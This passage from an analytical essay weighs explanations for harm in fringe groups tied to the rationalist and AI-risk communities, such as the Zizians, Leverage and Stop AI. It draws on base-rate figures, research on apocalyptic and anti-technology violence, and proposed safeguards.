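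Transgender people are more common in these groups than elsewhere, and Brennan thinks this is because many have lost their families and are looking for somewhere safe. Commenters in LessWrong's *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond* give a simpler explanation for the Zizians, that LaSota recruited among her friends. One commenter counted about a tenth of respondents to LessWrong's 2016 survey as transgender or non-binary. Nearly all of that tenth had nothing to do with LaSota.

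Io Dodds, a transgender journalist on the edge of the community, told New Humanist that discovering its ideas "felt like the world was at stake". The feeling faded as she transitioned and found other things to hold on to. Her experience suggests that how strongly someone feels a belief about AI can depend on what else they have in their life.

### Long conversations, lost sleep and dominant leaders

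Brennan's favourite question was what people did all day. Members of the troubled groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant someone intended to let their comrades down, while people from Benton House remembered scrambling thirty eggs in a wok. Brennan concludes that groups go wrong when they spend their time analysing their own members, because nothing outside the group can prove them mistaken.

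This pattern fits Leverage and Black Lotus very well, and it has little to do with beliefs about AI. CFAR looks like an exception because it also works on people's minds, but it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that didn't seem to help. Whether the pattern fits the Zizians is disputed. Brennan thinks it probably does, but the interviewee who described it most vividly, as ten friends in a house with the blackout curtains drawn, thinks it doesn't. It doesn't fit Stop AI at all.

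Lack of sleep is a related explanation. Commenters in the LessWrong thread pointed out that cults have traditionally kept recruits tired because tired people find it harder to disbelieve. LaSota's sleep practice would have had that effect without anyone giving an order. Trainers at Leverage also slept badly, and Taylor's psychosis followed three nights without sleep. Exhaustion can damage people's judgement whatever they believe, although their beliefs may keep them awake.

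Newspapers favour the explanation that a dominant leader caused the harm. Molle, in *Zizians, the rise of the vegan cult*, describes the Zizians as an organised network that grew radical under LaSota's leadership. The public evidence doesn't fully support that description, and nobody has charged LaSota with a killing. The explanation fits Black Lotus much better, since one former member thought the group was fine whenever Dill was away. The clearest case against it is Leverage, where Brennan's interviewees insisted that there was no single wrongdoer and that in the worst teams "everyone was a victim and everyone was a perpetrator". At Stop AI, Kirchner's alleged assault came just after the members had chosen somebody else to lead them.

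### People who already distrusted authority

In all these explanations, the harm comes from something that happened to people after they joined. In a 2022 essay, Brennan suggested that much of it comes from traits they already had. Sociologists use the term "cultic milieu" for a loose community of people who distrust authority, want to work things out for themselves and enjoy knowing what others don't. Such people move easily from one fringe belief to another, such as from astrology to aliens. Brennan thinks rationalists have the same type of personality, though they read economists instead of UFO enthusiasts. They are drawn to ideas that respectable people reject, some of which are correct.

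The theory explains why people with so much training in clear thinking keep turning to chakras, traditional Catholicism, demons or the far right, which had puzzled Brennan. It also weakens the case that beliefs about AI caused the harm. If the same kind of person is drawn to both warnings about superintelligence and strange small groups, the two will often go together even if neither causes the other. Someone who had never heard of AI risk might have joined a different odd group.

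However, the theory explains strange beliefs better than it explains harm. Most people who take up chakras are harmless, and so are most rationalists. It also doesn't explain followers well, because a person who truly distrusted authority would be unlikely to follow a leader. Taylor answers in the 2025 investigation that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Brennan adds that the Sequences seem to promise readers an art of thinking that will make them brilliant, happy and important. Some of those readers arrive hoping that somebody will remake their minds and give them a part in the plan to save humanity. They meet ordinary people who hold barbecues, and the most disappointed keep looking for someone who will offer what they hoped for.

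### The case of Maximilian Snyder

Snyder, who is accused of murdering Curtis Lind, matters to Brennan's argument because he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. Ian Leslie, in his newsletter The Ruffian, says outright that the two never met. A leader can't easily coerce someone she has never met, so if Snyder did kill Lind, he did it without LaSota keeping him awake, controlling his money or choosing his friends.

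But people other than LaSota could also have influenced him. Two months before Lind's death, he had applied for a marriage licence with Teresa Youngblut, according to the newsletter writer Max Read. One of LaSota's sympathisers at first thought it a stretch to connect the deaths, but after more of these ties became public, wrote in the LessWrong thread that people in the circle were clearly talking to each other and coordinating in some way. Research has also found that most terrorists who act alone have some social ties to a radical group.

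Loyalty to people he cared about would be enough to explain the alleged motive of silencing a witness, even without decision theory. His letter from jail to Yudkowsky suggests that rationalist ideas mattered to him, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, led to a killing.

Snyder's case counts against the simplest theory of coercion, in which a leader breaks her followers down in person. It is weak evidence that ideas alone can drive someone to murder, and even weaker evidence that ideas about AI can. If a jury acquits him, his case will not support any of these conclusions.

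### A few groups among thousands of people

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Abuse and murder are common, but murders linked to unusual beliefs, such as a theory about the two halves of the brain, are rare and get far more attention.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell whether the community is unusually violent. Americans commit around six murders a year for every 100,000 people. The table shows how many killings to expect at that rate in communities of different sizes, over three years around the time of the Zizian cases and over the 17 years since LessWrong opened. The sizes are guesses, because nobody knows how many rationalists there are.

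| Assumed number of rationalists | Killings expected in 3 years | Killings expected in 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 20,000 | 3.6 | 20.4 |

People connected with the Zizians are suspected of four killings. For a community of 5,000, that is far above the national homicide rate if counted over three years, but about equal to it over 17. The three-year count exaggerates the problem because one would choose those years only after learning of the killings. Comparing the community with the whole country understates it, since well-educated programmers rarely kill anyone. All four deaths also involve the same dozen or so people, so they are closer to one event than to four separate ones. The figures therefore don't show whether rationalists are more violent than similar people.

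High-demand groups are even harder to count. One effective altruist found it unusual for such a small community to have produced several cult-like groups. Another replied that the Bay Area has produced them at a high rate since the 1960s. Nobody seems to have made the best comparison, which would be with other Bay Area self-improvement groups, whose members are similar in age, education and income but have no particular view of AI.

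There is much clearer evidence that expecting a catastrophe is not enough to make people violent. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anybody. Many rationalists also think a catastrophe is more likely than not, and few of them have been violent.

### Research on apocalyptic movements and attacks on technology

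Scholars of religion reached a similar conclusion long ago. *Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* (Hall, 2022) covers peaceful movements that seek converts as well as militant ones that wage holy war. An encyclopedia article, *New Religious Movements*, adds that when violence happens, believers can be its victims as well as its perpetrators. In The Religious Studies Project's *Millennialism and Violence?*, the sociologist Eileen Barker told an interviewer that new religious movements have no necessary connection with apocalyptic thinking.

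Some of these scholars also find that believers who feel persecuted come to expect catastrophe more strongly, while those who reconcile with society expect it less. So conflict may produce apocalyptic belief as well as result from it. Read says the Zizians' blog posts suggest that the police response to their 2019 protest radicalised them further, though LaSota had most of her ideas about AI before then.

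The religious studies scholar David Mihalyfy, in *How Best to Explain Zizian-linked Violence?*, looks for warning signs in behaviour instead. He says one early sign of later violence is a leader who starts to disregard the law. He points to the abandoned tugboat, the trucks that got around permit rules and LaSota's allegedly staged death, though he calls this informed speculation. The sign needs refining, because Stop AI's members also broke the law and nearly all of them have stayed peaceful. They acted openly and expected to be arrested, whereas LaSota's circle was trying to avoid the authorities.

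Researchers on extremism have recently begun to group the Zizians with violent opponents of technology. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* mentions them alongside threats to data centres. Abrams writes that LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. That doesn't fit LaSota's blog, where she wants someone to build a superintelligence with the right values, or the victims, none of whom worked on AI.

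Moreno-Gama and Kirchner fit this research better. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism scholar, argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026) that fear of extinction is an unusual grievance because the harm hasn't happened yet. He thinks it can lead to violence only if people find the threat credible and believe that nobody will stop it by legitimate means. Attackers would then choose targets whose loss might delay AI, such as infrastructure or key staff. The list of names Moreno-Gama allegedly carried fits this pattern. Kirchner believed in the threat for at least a year while he worked within a nonviolent group, and his faith in protest seems to be what changed.

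Veilleux-Lepage says that grievances are necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. He accepts that hundreds of millions of people share the worries he describes and that only a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He also presents his argument as a framework that nobody has yet tested against data.

Even among attacks on technology, fear of superintelligence seems to be a minor motive. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) describes two attacks by anarchists. One group set fire to a French data centre campus and cited surveillance and the war in Gaza, while another network gave environmental reasons for attacking power cables, which left 45,000 Berlin homes without electricity. Lubrano thinks a sense of apocalyptic urgency runs through the whole phenomenon, but he says there is no proper database of such attacks, so nobody can work out how often that urgency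 leads to violence. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* similarly says that the attack on Altman's home and the shooting at an Indianapolis councillor's house that April don't by themselves amount to a movement.

### Is the whole community a doomsday movement?

Some critics look for the cause in the wider rationalist movement rather than in the splinter groups. Read argues that the whole rationalist programme "effectively generates potential cult subjects". He cites LessWrong's description of who will enjoy the site, which includes people who want to improve themselves, change their minds when they hear a good argument and aren't afraid of weird conclusions. He says each of these is a good quality, but together they describe someone who feels inadequate and whom a clever talker can persuade of anything. Such a person has given up the useful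 habit of saying "that sounds nuts" and walking away. Read thinks the movement has less in common with science than with Scientology and the self-improvement courses of 1970s California.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) more broadly accuses people who work on AI safety of "utopian-apocalyptic fantasies". It draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the field's ideas, including rationalism, back to eugenics. It mainly objects that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out the harm AI does to Black people. That is an argument about priorities, and whether it is right does not depend on what the splinter groups did.

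MIRI's early writing on friendly AI resembles that of a doomsday movement. It closely fits Hall's definition, which covers ideologies that expect one age to end, usually traumatically, and promise a golden age or some other salvation. The Zizians noticed this too. In their 2019 pamphlet, they mocked the choice of "Extinction vs Utopia" and asked why there should be only two futures.

Rationalists reply that their community lacks the features that make a cult dangerous. They say it has no leader members must obey, members can gain status by publishing a good criticism of Yudkowsky, and people who leave keep their friends, as the post-rationalists did. One member went through a popular list of ten warning signs and conceded only that many rationalists never feel good enough. A reader answered that a Mormon could defend Mormonism just as well from the inside. The same member denied any pattern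 of abuse, but Read quotes Bloomberg's report that five women had accused men in the community of sexual assault or misconduct.

The members are right that the community as a whole is not a high-demand group. Most rationalists have ordinary jobs and can ignore one another. But the community has supplied the ideas and recruits for several high-demand groups, and its defenders' list of warning signs doesn't address that. Neither side can settle whether the forecast of AI catastrophe is true by deciding what kind of movement made it.

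### Proposed safeguards

Most of Brennan's advice to individuals is about how to live, and little of it mentions AI. Brennan advises people to have friends who aren't rationalists, to keep their job, housing and therapy separate, and to do some things that can visibly fail. Brennan also advises them to be suspicious of a group whose conversations are long, tense and mostly about its own members, and not to join a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go. Before they accept what everyone around them believes, Brennan suggests they check the argument themselves or ask somebody the group didn't introduce them to.

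Brennan also recommends trusting an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is fine or that nothing else matters. Of Brennan's recommendations, this one bears most directly on AI risk. Following it would mean being careful with MIRI's extinction argument, which is long and fairly abstract, but not necessarily rejecting it.

The recommendation to do things that can fail has the best evidence. Leverage's practical teams, Benton House and CFAR all did better than the groups that mainly studied themselves, though this comes from a few people's memories. Separating therapy from employment needs less proof, because psychologists' professional rules already discourage them from treating people they have power over.

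Brennan suggests that the community tell newcomers how unlikely they are to get a job in AI safety, and not treat those who don't get one as though their lives were pointless. If despair drives people into bad groups, this should help, but nobody has tried to measure whether it does. Brennan also wants rationalists to talk more about Yudkowsky's "ethical injunctions" against doing terrible things. Dodds describes a "little alarm" that most people feel when a chain of reasoning reaches a monstrous conclusion, for instance that somebody's moral failings mean they no longer count as a person. An injunction is a way of deciding in advance to obey that alarm. Yudkowsky's essay on the subject went online 14 years before the first killing, so publishing the advice is not enough.

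Another suggestion is to stay friends with people whose group is going wrong and keep having normal conversations with them. This can clash with protecting everyone else. CFAR had reasons to stop inviting LaSota, and Stop AI had to keep Kirchner away from the man he had allegedly punched. An organisation can ban someone while a few old friends keep in touch, but those friends may be taking a risk.

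Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage are more concerned with how governments respond. Both warn against treating critics of AI as extremists, because that would confirm the belief that peaceful methods are useless. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern. Veilleux-Lepage says machine-breaking in 19th-century Britain seems to have faded where regulation and welfare eventually arrived, though he says the historical record is contested.

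Abrams wants technology leaders to use less apocalyptic language. In an interview with The National (2026), Veilleux-Lepage similarly blames "AI evangelism", meaning businessmen's talk of AI as unstoppable and certain to change everything. No study has tested whether milder language would prevent attacks. But people who expect extinction could at least avoid saying that it is inevitable. Someone who joins a campaign because the danger is great has little reason to stay after hearing that nothing can prevent it.
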